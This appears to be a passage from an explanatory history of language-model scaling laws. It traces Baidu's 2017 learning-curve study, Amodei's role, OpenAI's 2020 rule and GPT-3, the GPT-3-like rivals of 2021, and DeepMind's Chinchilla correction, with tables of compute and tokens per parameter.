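| Heewoo Jun | 2017 scaling study | OpenAI, by 2020 | None listed |
| Sharan Narang | 2017 scaling study | Google, by October 2019 | None listed |
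| Yanqi Zhou | 2017 scaling study | Google, by October 2019 | None listed |

None of the nine researchers who wrote the 2017 study co-wrote OpenAI's January 2020 paper or appears in its acknowledgements. One of the nine, Jun, co-wrote OpenAI's October 2020 paper on images, video and mathematics, so he could have influenced that work directly. Two others, Narang and Zhou, co-wrote the T5 paper, which shows that Baidu's experience of scaling spread to Google as well.

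Child had a closer connection to Hestness than the table suggests, because they had co-written a 2017 Baidu paper on recognising spoken keywords. But Child's listed contribution to OpenAI's study was to its software. Amodei's role gave him more influence over the study's research questions.

### Amodei's account of 2014

Amodei came to Baidu in 2014 from cancer research at Stanford. Huxiu's *百度最狠前员工* (roughly, "Baidu's fiercest former employee", 2026) reports that Greg Diamos had seen code Amodei wrote at Stanford and urged the laboratory to hire him. If that is right, Diamos, who later ran Baidu's scaling study, had helped recruit Amodei, who later guided OpenAI's. The article also traces the intuition behind scaling laws to Baidu, but its account would need support from other sources. It appeared the day after the stock market debut of Anthropic, the AI company Amodei co-founded, and played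 on the irony that a critic of China's technology industry had started at a Chinese company.

Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that he formed his view of scaling gradually between 2014 and 2017. Baidu had asked him and his colleagues to build the best speech recogniser they could, and had given them plenty of data and GPUs. He was new to the field and tried the most obvious changes, such as adding layers to the network, training it for longer, and using new data with fewer repetitions. He remembered seeing "very consistent patterns", but he assumed at first that they held only for speech or for a narrow class of models.

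"Deep Speech 2" (2015) reports gains from both more data and a larger network, so the main observation does not depend on Amodei's recollection in the 2023 interview.

Amodei credited other people and projects with convincing him that the pattern was general. Shortly before OpenAI began, he met Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that what he had seen in speech was not an accident. He then looked for the same pattern in other areas, including robotics and systems that played the video game Dota, and said he found it each time. He became convinced about language through GPT-1, in which his colleague Alec Radford showed that a network trained to predict text could be adapted to many other tasks.

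By Amodei's account, the idea began at Baidu and became general after he left. He did not mention the 2017 paper when he explained how his views formed.

Amodei's dates are too imprecise to rule out influence from Baidu's December 2017 paper. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017 and had set it out in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He also said that he wrote it just after GPT-1 came out, which would put the document in mid-2018. Baidu's paper could therefore have appeared after he formed the hypothesis but before he wrote it down.

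Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he and a group at OpenAI were "among the first to recognize" scaling laws in 2019 and 2020. That is reasonable if he meant the laws his group measured for language models. If he meant predictable improvement in general, the claim conflicts with his own account of 2014 and leaves out Baidu's study.

OpenAI's staff could also have learned about the study without reading it. Hestness spoke in September 2018 in San Francisco, where OpenAI was based, and the O'Reilly programme included the finding that both error and model size follow power laws as the training set grows. There is no record of whether anyone from OpenAI attended.

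### The physicists' route to scaling

Amodei's history does not settle how much of OpenAI's paper came from Baidu. Kaplan and McCandlish, who led the research, had trained as theoretical physicists and had not worked at Baidu. Kaplan was still at Johns Hopkins University. Physicists often look for simple relations between large-scale quantities when the underlying details are too complicated to follow, and Kaplan and colleagues approached language models this way. They compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. They hoped someone would find a theory that explained their laws, much as statistical mechanics explains thermodynamics.

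The two groups also drew on different sources. Kaplan and colleagues cite physics research on long-range correlations in written text, which may help explain why their models predicted later words in a passage better than earlier ones. They also cite theory from other kinds of statistical model in which the exponent roughly reflects how many features of the data matter. Hestness and colleagues had thought more about the hardware demands of larger models.

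The technical steps also differ. OpenAI's rule for allocating compute uses the critical batch size, which McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei had studied in 2018, while Baidu had no law for how batch size should change. Both laboratories counted six operations per parameter, but this match does not suggest copying, because anyone who does the arithmetic gets about the same figure.

The two laboratories also reached opposite conclusions about whether data or model size should grow faster, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out. This disagreement is good evidence that OpenAI did not take its exponents from Baidu.

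This does not show that the physicists came up with the idea alone. Their physics training better explains how they analysed the curves than why OpenAI expected to find them. Amodei had worked with both of them on batch size before advising them on scaling, and he already had several years of experience with the pattern.

OpenAI developed its method and its rule for allocating compute independently of Baidu, but its expectation that larger models and more data would bring predictable gains came from Amodei, who had seen that pattern at Baidu. It is uncertain whether the 2017 paper added anything to what he already knew. The 2017 paper and OpenAI's paper look more like separate continuations of the 2015 speech work, by Diamos and his colleagues at Baidu and by Amodei at OpenAI, than like a first discovery and its successor.

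## GPT-3 and the rival models of 2021

Four months after publishing its scaling laws, OpenAI described GPT-3, which tested them at a much larger scale. It had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) credits Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and with using the scaling laws to guide decisions about its size and data. Amodei led the project.

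### A test of the 2020 laws

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages. This took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI trained seven smaller versions on the same number of tokens, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and added six tiny models to extend the graph of loss against compute. The earlier trend continued for two more orders of magnitude with only a slight departure from the predicted line. (The constants OpenAI had published in January give a loss of about 1.8 at GPT-3's compute.)

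This was good evidence for the compute law's forecast, but it hardly tested the rule for allocating compute, because no other version of GPT-3 used the same amount of compute. The next-largest version had 13 billion parameters and used about a fourteenth as much. A smaller model trained on more text might have beaten GPT-3, but these experiments could not have shown that.

GPT-3 did not follow the rule exactly either. For GPT-3's compute, the January constants give an optimum of about 335 billion parameters and 155 billion tokens, so the model was about half the optimal size and was trained on nearly twice the text. It still departed sharply from earlier practice. RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model, had 355 million parameters and processed 2 trillion tokens, counting repeats. With about the same compute as RoBERTa-Large, OpenAI trained a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens.

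The lower loss came with abilities that people could see. A user could put a few worked examples in the prompt and GPT-3 would continue the pattern, with no change to its parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4% this way, compared with a previous best of 68.0%. Other researchers had recently cited LAMBADA to argue that further scaling was not the way forward, because doubling a model's size had added only 1.5 points. GPT-3 remained weak at some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Participants in the discussions summarized in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from enlarging the model and its training data.

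Brown and colleagues reported the number of layers, width, batch size and learning rate of every version of GPT-3, as well as the mixture of training text and the compute. They also reported that a bug had left some test questions in the training text, and that retraining to fix it would have cost too much. But OpenAI did not release the trained parameters or the training software, and outsiders could use GPT-3 only through an online service.

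### The models that followed

The table lists the best-known models that followed GPT-3, with months counted from May 2020. Each model is dated by its public release or paper, which can come long after its training.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Months after GPT-3 | Evidence of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 207 billion | 40 billion | 11 | No few-shot results for the largest version |
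| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion (sparse) | Not published | 13 | No paper on the full model |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 15 | About level with GPT-3 in its developer's tests |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | September 2021 | 82 billion | 300 billion | 16 | Few-shot scores below those of specially trained Korean models |
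| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 246 billion | 180 billion | 17 | Record scores on Chinese tests |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 17 | Slightly ahead of GPT-3 on most shared tests |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 19 | Better than GPT-3 overall |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Lab | December 2021 | 260 billion | Unclear | 19 | Beat earlier models on 68 datasets |
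| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | 300 billion, with repeats | 24 | About 2% less accurate than GPT-3 |
| BLOOM | BigScience, a research collaboration | July 2022 | 176 billion | About 350 billion | 26 | Behind GPT-3 and OPT-175B on LAMBADA |

Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, suggest using parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance. PanGu-α shows how rough that proxy can be. It had more parameters than GPT-3 but used only about a sixth of the training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. This estimate relies on Ding and Xiao's report that the team stopped after 40 billion tokens, although the settings that Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) list in *PanGu-α* would cover about 400 billion. The loss was still falling at the end, and Zeng and colleagues called their model under-trained. They ran their few-shot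 tests only on versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, so the paper does not show whether the largest version had the few-shot ability that had made GPT-3 famous.

The press was quicker to treat the two models as equals. VentureBeat ran the headline *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3*, although the article noted several paragraphs later that Huawei's model had received too little training.

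HyperCLOVA's announcement also described a larger model than its paper did. Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced a version with 204 billion parameters in May 2021. Its September paper, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, covers models of up to 82 billion. In the paper's few-shot tests, the largest model trailed older, specially trained systems on all six tasks. Increasing the model's size from 13 billion to 82 billion parameters raised accuracy at classifying film reviews only from 87.9% to 88.2%, though gains on other tasks were larger.

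Training compute figures can be hard to compare because developers may count operations differently. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, put Yuan 1.0's training compute at 4,095 petaflop/s-days, a little above GPT-3's. That figure matches 8 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, while OpenAI used 6 × N × D. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Yuan 1.0* that they saved memory by recalculating intermediate results during training, which would account for the extra two operations per parameter per token. By OpenAI's method, Yuan 1.0 used about 3,070 petaflop/s-days, 16% less than GPT-3.

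A later Chinese model gives more evidence that size was a poor guide to performance. Tsinghua University's *GLM-130B* reports that its model, with 130 billion parameters, beat the 260-billion-parameter ERNIE 3.0 Titan by 24% on seven Chinese tests. GLM-130B had trained on over 400 billion tokens. Its own developers made the comparison, and the two models also differed in design, so the extra training text may not fully explain the result.

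### Why sparse models need a separate count

Wu Dao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, and English-language reports described it as the largest language model ever. It was a mixture of experts, a design that contains many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them. GPT-3 is dense, so every token uses nearly all of its parameters. For a sparse model like Wu Dao 2.0, the N in C ≈ 6 × N × D must count only the parameters each token uses, which can be a small fraction of the total.

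Alibaba's M6-10T, from October 2021, is an extreme case. By Ding and Xiao's figures, it had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used about 1/57 of the compute, so plotting both models on one graph of loss against parameter count would be meaningless.

Ding and Xiao also found that Wu Dao 2.0 was a series of separate models rather than one system. According to *CPM-2* (2021), the language model in that series came in a dense version with 11 billion parameters and a sparse one with 198 billion. Wu and colleagues knew of no sparse model that anyone had tested the way OpenAI had tested GPT-3, without retraining it for each task.

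### Baidu's own large model

Baidu released ERNIE 3.0 Titan in December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3 and four years after Hestness and colleagues published their learning curves. The state-sponsored Peng Cheng Lab supplied some of the computing power.

Baidu does not seem to have used its own laboratory's 2017 curves to plan Titan. The company's previous model, ERNIE 3.0, had 10 billion parameters and trained on 375 billion tokens. Titan was 26 times as large, and the 2017 curve for word models pairs that increase with more than 100 times as much text. Ding and Xiao give two conflicting figures for Titan's compute. The higher one, about 3,634 petaflop/s-days, is enough to train on roughly 200 billion tokens, and the lower one on fewer than 30 billion. By either figure, Baidu made a much larger model and trained it on less text than before, which is much closer to OpenAI's approach than to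 the 2017 curves.

### How GPT-3-like models spread

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier completed for Rethink Priorities in late 2022, examines nine models, including GPT-3. It counts a model as GPT-3-like if it is dense, predicts text one token at a time, and took at least 10^23 operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's compute. This excludes PanGu-α and Wu Dao 2.0. HyperCLOVA qualifies only because Naver trained a version on 300 billion tokens for its product. Most of the tests in the HyperCLOVA paper used a version trained on 150 billion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^22 operations.

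Cottier found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, 7 months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but that it took 23 months for anyone to complete a deliberate replication and share the trained parameters. (The table above has 24 because it counts calendar months.) Meta did this with OPT-175B, though researchers needed its approval to download the parameters.

Cottier concluded in his study for Rethink Priorities that the main obstacle was compute. He estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $33 million, and that failed attempts and preliminary experiments brought the total to about $49 million. Meta's final run two years later cost less, an estimated $1.7 million, partly because it used newer processors. He estimated that compute in a typical project cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a range of 3 to 81 times.

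Engineering skill came second. Cottier judged that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters. Money and skill could partly replace each other. He thought that only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with $2 million for compute, but that about four suitably experienced people could have done it with $10 million, because they could have afforded more mistakes.

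Published details helped only modestly. Cottier estimated that knowing all of a model's training settings saves about 8% of the compute needed to replicate it. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, may have saved a month by copying GPT-3's settings for a smaller model. Free software also helped. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the same project, Cottier found that OPT-175B, Jurassic-1, BLOOM and other models were built partly with Nvidia's Megatron-LM code.

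Google and DeepMind already had the processors, engineers and data. Cottier thought their main obstacle was not realising how useful a model like GPT-3 would be and how predictable the gains from scale were. If so, the scaling curves that Baidu and OpenAI had already published were not enough to persuade them, which supports the view that the Baidu paper had less influence because it lacked a demonstration.

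The evidence that GPT-3 sped up work on rival models is modest. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues there had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, well before OpenAI announced GPT-3, though he said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He warned that many of his conclusions rested on argument and intuition, and that his cases all came from one narrow field.

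### What the lag measures

DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 and announced it a year later. Cottier guessed that OpenAI had likewise finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing it. DeepMind's lag therefore depends on which dates one compares:

- from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training, 7 months
- from the end of one training run to the end of the other, about 14 months
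- from one publication to the other, 19 months

The middle figure is the best measure of how far DeepMind lagged in building such a model, but it relies on Cottier's guess. The shortest gives some indication of how quickly DeepMind could respond, though Irving's account suggests that DeepMind had a head start. The longest reflects both technical progress and decisions about when to publish. Cottier thought both companies had held their papers back for months, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

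If GPT-3 was finished in October 2019, OpenAI would already have had the result when it published its scaling laws in January 2020. The company may still have made its forecast before running the test, as the GPT-3 paper's credits suggest, but outsiders would not have seen the forecast until afterward.

GPT-3 may also have arrived unusually early. Cottier averaged three rough estimates of when people would have expected a model of its scale, and concluded that it came about 11 months early. If so, some of the followers' lag reflects OpenAI's willingness to spend more money sooner. But the estimates range from 2 to 25 months after GPT-3's publication, and one rests on a single researcher's remark, so the average is not very informative.

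In 2021, VentureBeat reported a forecast by researchers from OpenAI and Stanford that developers of large models might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their work. Gopher fits that forecast if one counts from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training, but no outsider could have known this until a year later. PanGu-α matched GPT-3's size after 11 months, but its developers did not show that it performed as well. Nearly two years passed before researchers could obtain a comparable model from outside the company that developed it.

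### Which followers copied OpenAI's allocation

The next table compares each dense model's tokens per parameter with the ratio that OpenAI's 2020 rule gives for the same compute. It omits ERNIE 3.0 Titan, whose token count is unclear. Compute is 6 × N × D throughout.

| Model | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Tokens per parameter | Ratio under the 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 575 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
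| HyperCLOVA | 1,710 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 3,070 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 3,650 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| OPT-175B | 3,650 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Jurassic-1 | 3,710 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| BLOOM | 4,280 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Gopher | 5,830 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 9,940 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Like OpenAI's GPT-3, the rival models of 2021 were all large and trained on little text for their size. Models before 2020 were trained on far more tokens per parameter: about 90 for the largest version of Google's T5 and over 5,000 for RoBERTa-Large. Yuan 1.0 and Megatron-Turing NLG came closest to the size that OpenAI's scaling rule recommends for their compute, while PanGu-α was more than twice the recommended size for its compute.

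The other developers seem to have copied GPT-3 more than they followed OpenAI's scaling rule. HyperCLOVA, Jurassic-1, Gopher and OPT-175B all trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 did, although their sizes ranged from 82 billion to 280 billion parameters. Under OpenAI's rule, the amount of text should grow slowly with compute, but these developers did not increase it at all. Kim and colleagues say they modelled HyperCLOVA's design on GPT-3 and chose sizes between OpenAI's versions with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues cite the 2020 laws as evidence that larger models do better, but they designed Yuan 1.0 largely around their hardware. They gave it a limited number of wide layers because a deep model leaves more processors idle while they wait for one another.

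The Asian labs had more text than they used, so a shortage of text does not explain their models' low ratios of tokens to parameters. Huawei and its partners had prepared about 258 billion tokens and used 40 billion. Naver had 562 billion and used at most 300 billion. Inspur trained on 180 billion tokens but had five terabytes of filtered Chinese text, which would be over a trillion tokens at PanGu-α's ratio of tokens to bytes. All three could have used the same compute to train a smaller model on more of the text they had already collected.

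## DeepMind's 2022 correction

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) proposed a new rule for allocating compute, under which model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The researchers predicted from this rule that a smaller model trained on more data would outperform Gopher, then DeepMind's largest model, which had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. They tested the prediction by spending about the same compute on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

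### Over 400 training runs

DeepMind derived the rule from more than 400 smaller models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many of OpenAI's 2020 models had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann and colleagues counted embedding parameters, which OpenAI had left out. They also counted the training operations in detail, and for six model sizes their totals came within about 10% of 6 × N × D.

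Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size for several different lengths and matched the learning rate schedule to each run. The learning rate fell smoothly to a tenth of its peak by the end of training, so the network's weights changed in large steps early and fine ones late. A long run stopped halfway misses these fine adjustments, so its loss is higher than that of a run planned to end there. A schedule more than 25% longer than the run clearly hurt the result. OpenAI had used one schedule length for most of its runs, which Hoffmann and colleagues thought had contributed to its preference for large models.

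They then used the results to find the best split of compute in three ways.

### The lower envelope of the training curves

For the first estimate, the researchers trained models with 70 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. They then plotted loss against compute for every run and found the envelope of the curves, which is the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute. At 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run was on the envelope, how large its model was and how many tokens it had processed.

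The optimal model size and amount of training text both grew as C^0.50, so ten times the compute should be spent on a model 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as much text. OpenAI's figures were 5.4 and 1.9. All the points on the envelope came from the last 15% of a run, when the learning rate had almost finished falling. This fits the researchers' view that unfinished runs are misleading.

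### Curves at fixed compute

The next method uses only the final loss of each run. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and trained models of many sizes at each budget. The budget and the model's size together determine how much text the model can train on. With 3 × 10^21 operations, a model with 1 billion parameters can train on 500 billion tokens, one with 5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and one with 16 billion parameters on about 31 billion tokens.

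For each compute budget C, the graph of loss against model size is U-shaped. Loss is higher on the left because the models are too small to learn much from their text, and higher on the right because they have too little text to learn from. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best model size. Across the nine budgets, the best size grew as C^0.49 and the best amount of text as C^0.51.

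This method is the most direct of the three, because it compares finished runs at equal compute and needs no overall formula for the loss. When the researchers repeatedly refitted the curves to random samples of 80% of the data, the exponent for model size mostly fell between 0.46 and 0.53, far from OpenAI's 0.73. They also repeated the experiment on two other datasets, using four compute budgets for each. The exponent was 0.50 for a public collection of web pages and 0.53 for computer code.

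### A fitted formula

Finally, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted one formula to the final losses from both sets of experiments:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Like the core of Rosenfeld's 2019 formula, this formula adds a floor on the loss, a penalty for limited model size and a penalty for limited data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

As in the algebra that Rosenfeld's group left unfinished, the best split is where a 1% change in size and a 1% change in data would alter the loss equally. In DeepMind's notation, that means

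α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The size penalty should therefore be 0.28/0.34, or about 82%, of the data penalty at every budget. To keep that ratio as compute grows, N^α has to grow in proportion to D^β, which means that D grows as N^(α/β). Compute is proportional to N × D, so it grows as N^(1 + α/β). Turning this around gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

If α and β were equal, both exponents would be one half. The rounded constants give 0.45 for size and 0.55 for data, while the published values are 0.46 and 0.54, probably because they were calculated from unrounded constants. Data grows slightly faster than size because its penalty shrinks more slowly, so keeping the two penalties in balance takes more extra data. When size and data grow at these rates, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor.

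The table compares the three estimates. The last column shows the best model for Gopher's compute, which Hoffmann and colleagues took to be 5.76 × 10^23 operations.

| Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Best size at Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower envelope | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion |
| Fixed compute | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion |
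| OpenAI's 2020 rule | 0.73 | 0.27 | roughly 500 billion |

The three methods are not fully independent, because the formula was fitted to runs from the other two. It also gives a noticeably smaller optimal model size. Hoffmann and colleagues explained that the larger runs implied smaller models, and that their fitting procedure gave less weight to the small runs. Later researchers also found errors in this fit. Still, in all three estimates the best model is less than a quarter of Gopher's size.

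### Twenty tokens per parameter

If model size and data grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. In the paper's projections from the lower envelope, the ratio is 20 to 22 tokens per parameter for models of every size, and this became the rule of thumb. The other two methods agree with this ratio for small models but not for large ones.

| Parameters | Lower envelope | Fixed compute | Fitted formula |
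|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 175 billion | 21 | 25 | 69 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

A small difference in the exponents causes this spread. With exponents of 0.46 and 0.54, the ratio grows as C^0.08, or by about 20% for every tenfold increase in compute, which compounds over many orders of magnitude.

The rule makes planning simple. If D = 20N, then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so the best model size is the square root of C/120. For GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 operations, this gives about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of the model's actual size, and 1 trillion tokens. To justify a model of GPT-3's size, a developer would need about 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times what OpenAI used. (The paper's text gives 4.2 trillion, but its table gives 3.7 trillion.)

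Komatsuzaki had also proposed a constant ratio in 2019, but it was five tokens per parameter and was based on three small models. DeepMind's ratio is based on far more evidence, though it is still an empirical estimate for one kind of model. *EfficientLLM* (2025) notes that the exact ratio may vary. It should also depend on the vocabulary, because splitting the same text into shorter pieces produces more tokens.

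### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues first compared the two rules on a small scale. For 10^21 operations, OpenAI's rule gave a model size of 4.68 billion parameters and the lower envelope gave 2.86 billion. They trained models close to those sizes, using the same batch size, learning rate and proportions for both. The smaller model trained on about 60 billion tokens and the larger on about 35 billion, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

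For the large test, they chose a size at the upper end of their estimates, partly because a smaller model would have needed even more text. The two budgets were close but not identical:

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion = 5.04 × 10^23 operations
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.88 × 10^23 operations

By this estimate, Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher. DeepMind's summary, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022), gives 1.3 trillion training tokens for Chinchilla, which would make the difference 8%.

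The fitted formula suggests that the extra compute mattered little. If Chinchilla's training had stopped at Gopher's compute, it would have kept about seven eighths of its improvement over Gopher. Gopher's size penalty is about 0.05 and its data penalty about 0.25, so most of its avoidable loss came from too little text. Chinchilla's size penalty is 0.03 higher and its data penalty 0.09 lower, which reduces the loss by about 0.06 overall. By the same formula, even a model of unlimited size trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have done no better than Chinchilla.

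The benchmark results favoured Chinchilla by margins that varied a good deal:

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% | 43.9% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% | not given |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% | 46.8% (different prompt) |
| Natural Questions, factual questions with 64 examples | 35.5% | 28.2% | 29.9% |
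| LAMBADA, last word of a passage, no examples | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.2% |
| HellaSwag, common sense, no examples | 80.8% | 79.2% | 78.9% |

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its average score was also higher than a group of 73 forecasters had predicted the best model would reach in June 2023, more than a year later. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the two models tied at 81.8%.

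Chinchilla also predicted text better on every part of a large collection of language modelling tests. Hoffmann and colleagues gave these results less weight because four times as much training text is more likely to include some of the test passages. They were less concerned about this for MMLU and BIG-bench.

With a quarter of the parameters, the trained model also needed roughly a quarter of the computation to process each token, and much less memory. The model that made the best use of training compute under DeepMind's rule was therefore far cheaper to run than its rivals.

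### How much one comparison can settle

Under OpenAI's rule, the best model for this budget would have been even larger than Gopher, so a model of 70 billion parameters should have performed much worse. Instead, it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. DeepMind had forecast this result from much smaller runs, and the largest budget in its fixed-compute experiments was about 1/190 of Gopher's. Together, the forecast and the result are strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute.

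The comparison is much weaker evidence about which model size is best. DeepMind did not train a model with 40 billion parameters, the best size according to the fitted formula, or one with 120 billion, and either might have beaten Chinchilla. Two models at one budget also cannot confirm an exponent that describes how the best size changes with the budget. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had no tests at intermediate scales. They had also trained Chinchilla only once because of the cost.

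The two models also differed in ways other than size and data. Chinchilla used AdamW, an improved version of Gopher's optimiser, and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. It also had a slightly different vocabulary and mixture of text. On a model with 680 million parameters, the new optimiser and the extra precision together clearly lowered the loss. Nobody measured their effect at Gopher's scale, so some of the benchmark gap may come from these changes rather than the new allocation.

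The small test at 10^21 operations held the training setup fixed and supported the same rule. Together with the fixed-compute curves, this makes it unlikely that the optimiser explains the whole result. There is also some evidence that DeepMind's correction did not go far enough. The envelope bent slightly at high compute, and fits to the largest runs alone gave smaller optimal models than fits to all the runs. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size for large compute budgets.

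### From Gopher to publication

Gopher's training took 920 hours and ended in December 2020. A year later, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) described the model in *Scaling Language Models* and reported that its loss on several tests was worse than the trend from its smaller versions predicted. They concluded that either Gopher was "under-trained" or the power law was failing at that scale. The experiments could not separate the two explanations because all six models in the Gopher family had trained on 300 billion tokens.

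It is unclear when DeepMind found that training a smaller model on more data was more efficient. Rae and colleagues listed several promising ways to make training more efficient, including mixtures of experts and models that look up text in a database, but did not mention this one. Jordan Hoffmann and Sebastian Borgeaud, two of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, had helped design Gopher's training. They may not yet have had a firm result in December 2021, or they may have been saving it for their own paper. In February 2022, a DeepMind paper on mixtures of experts that both men co-wrote still compared models trained on a fixed number of tokens.

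Hoffmann posted the paper on 29 March 2022, about 15 months after Gopher finished training and less than four months after the Gopher paper. At the speed of Gopher's run, Chinchilla would have taken about six weeks to train, so DeepMind had probably settled on the model's size by the middle of February 2022 and must have run many of the smaller experiments before that. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

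### Adoption

The large models released in the following months did not follow the rule, since their developers had planned them earlier. Google's PaLM, released within two weeks of the paper, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 768 billion tokens, about 1.4 per parameter. It beat Chinchilla on a range of tasks but used about five times the compute. In their April summary, Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model with 140 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens would have been a better use of PaLM's compute budget. OPT-175B and BLOOM also fell far short of 20 tokens per parameter.

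By early 2023, new models reflected the change. Meta's largest LLaMA model, released that February, had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 22 per parameter. But the smallest had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, roughly 150 per parameter. Meta trained it far past DeepMind's ratio to get a good model that needed little compute to run.

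As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users has reason to use more tokens per parameter. By DeepMind's fitted formula, a model half the best size can reach the same loss with about 20% more training compute, and it then needs half as much compute to process each token. But at a quarter of the best size, matching the loss takes nearly three times the training compute.

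## Why the 2020 and 2022 rules disagreed

As training compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 under OpenAI's 2020 rule and as about C^0.50 under DeepMind's 2022 rule. The two rules give similar plans for only a few times more compute, but the gap widens as compute grows further. The table starts from a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens and multiplies the compute by a thousand.

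| | OpenAI's rule | DeepMind's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in model size | 155 times | 32 times |
| Growth in training text | 6.5 times | 32 times |
| Resulting parameters | 155 billion | 32 billion |
| Resulting training tokens | 129 billion | 632 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 0.8 | 20 |

For one petaflop/s-day of compute, OpenAI's constants give 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, which is close to DeepMind's ratio. The two laboratories therefore roughly agreed about models with a billion parameters but disagreed about how fast model size should grow with compute. OpenAI's models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, so nearly all of its evidence came from below the point where the rules agree, while the large models that it and others went on to plan were far above it. An error that affected only the smallest models could therefore have distorted the growth rate used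 to plan the largest ones.

### DeepMind's explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning rate schedule. They argued that OpenAI had judged short training by losses partway through long runs, before the learning rate had fallen, which made short training look worse than it was. They also thought the small size of most of OpenAI's models contributed.

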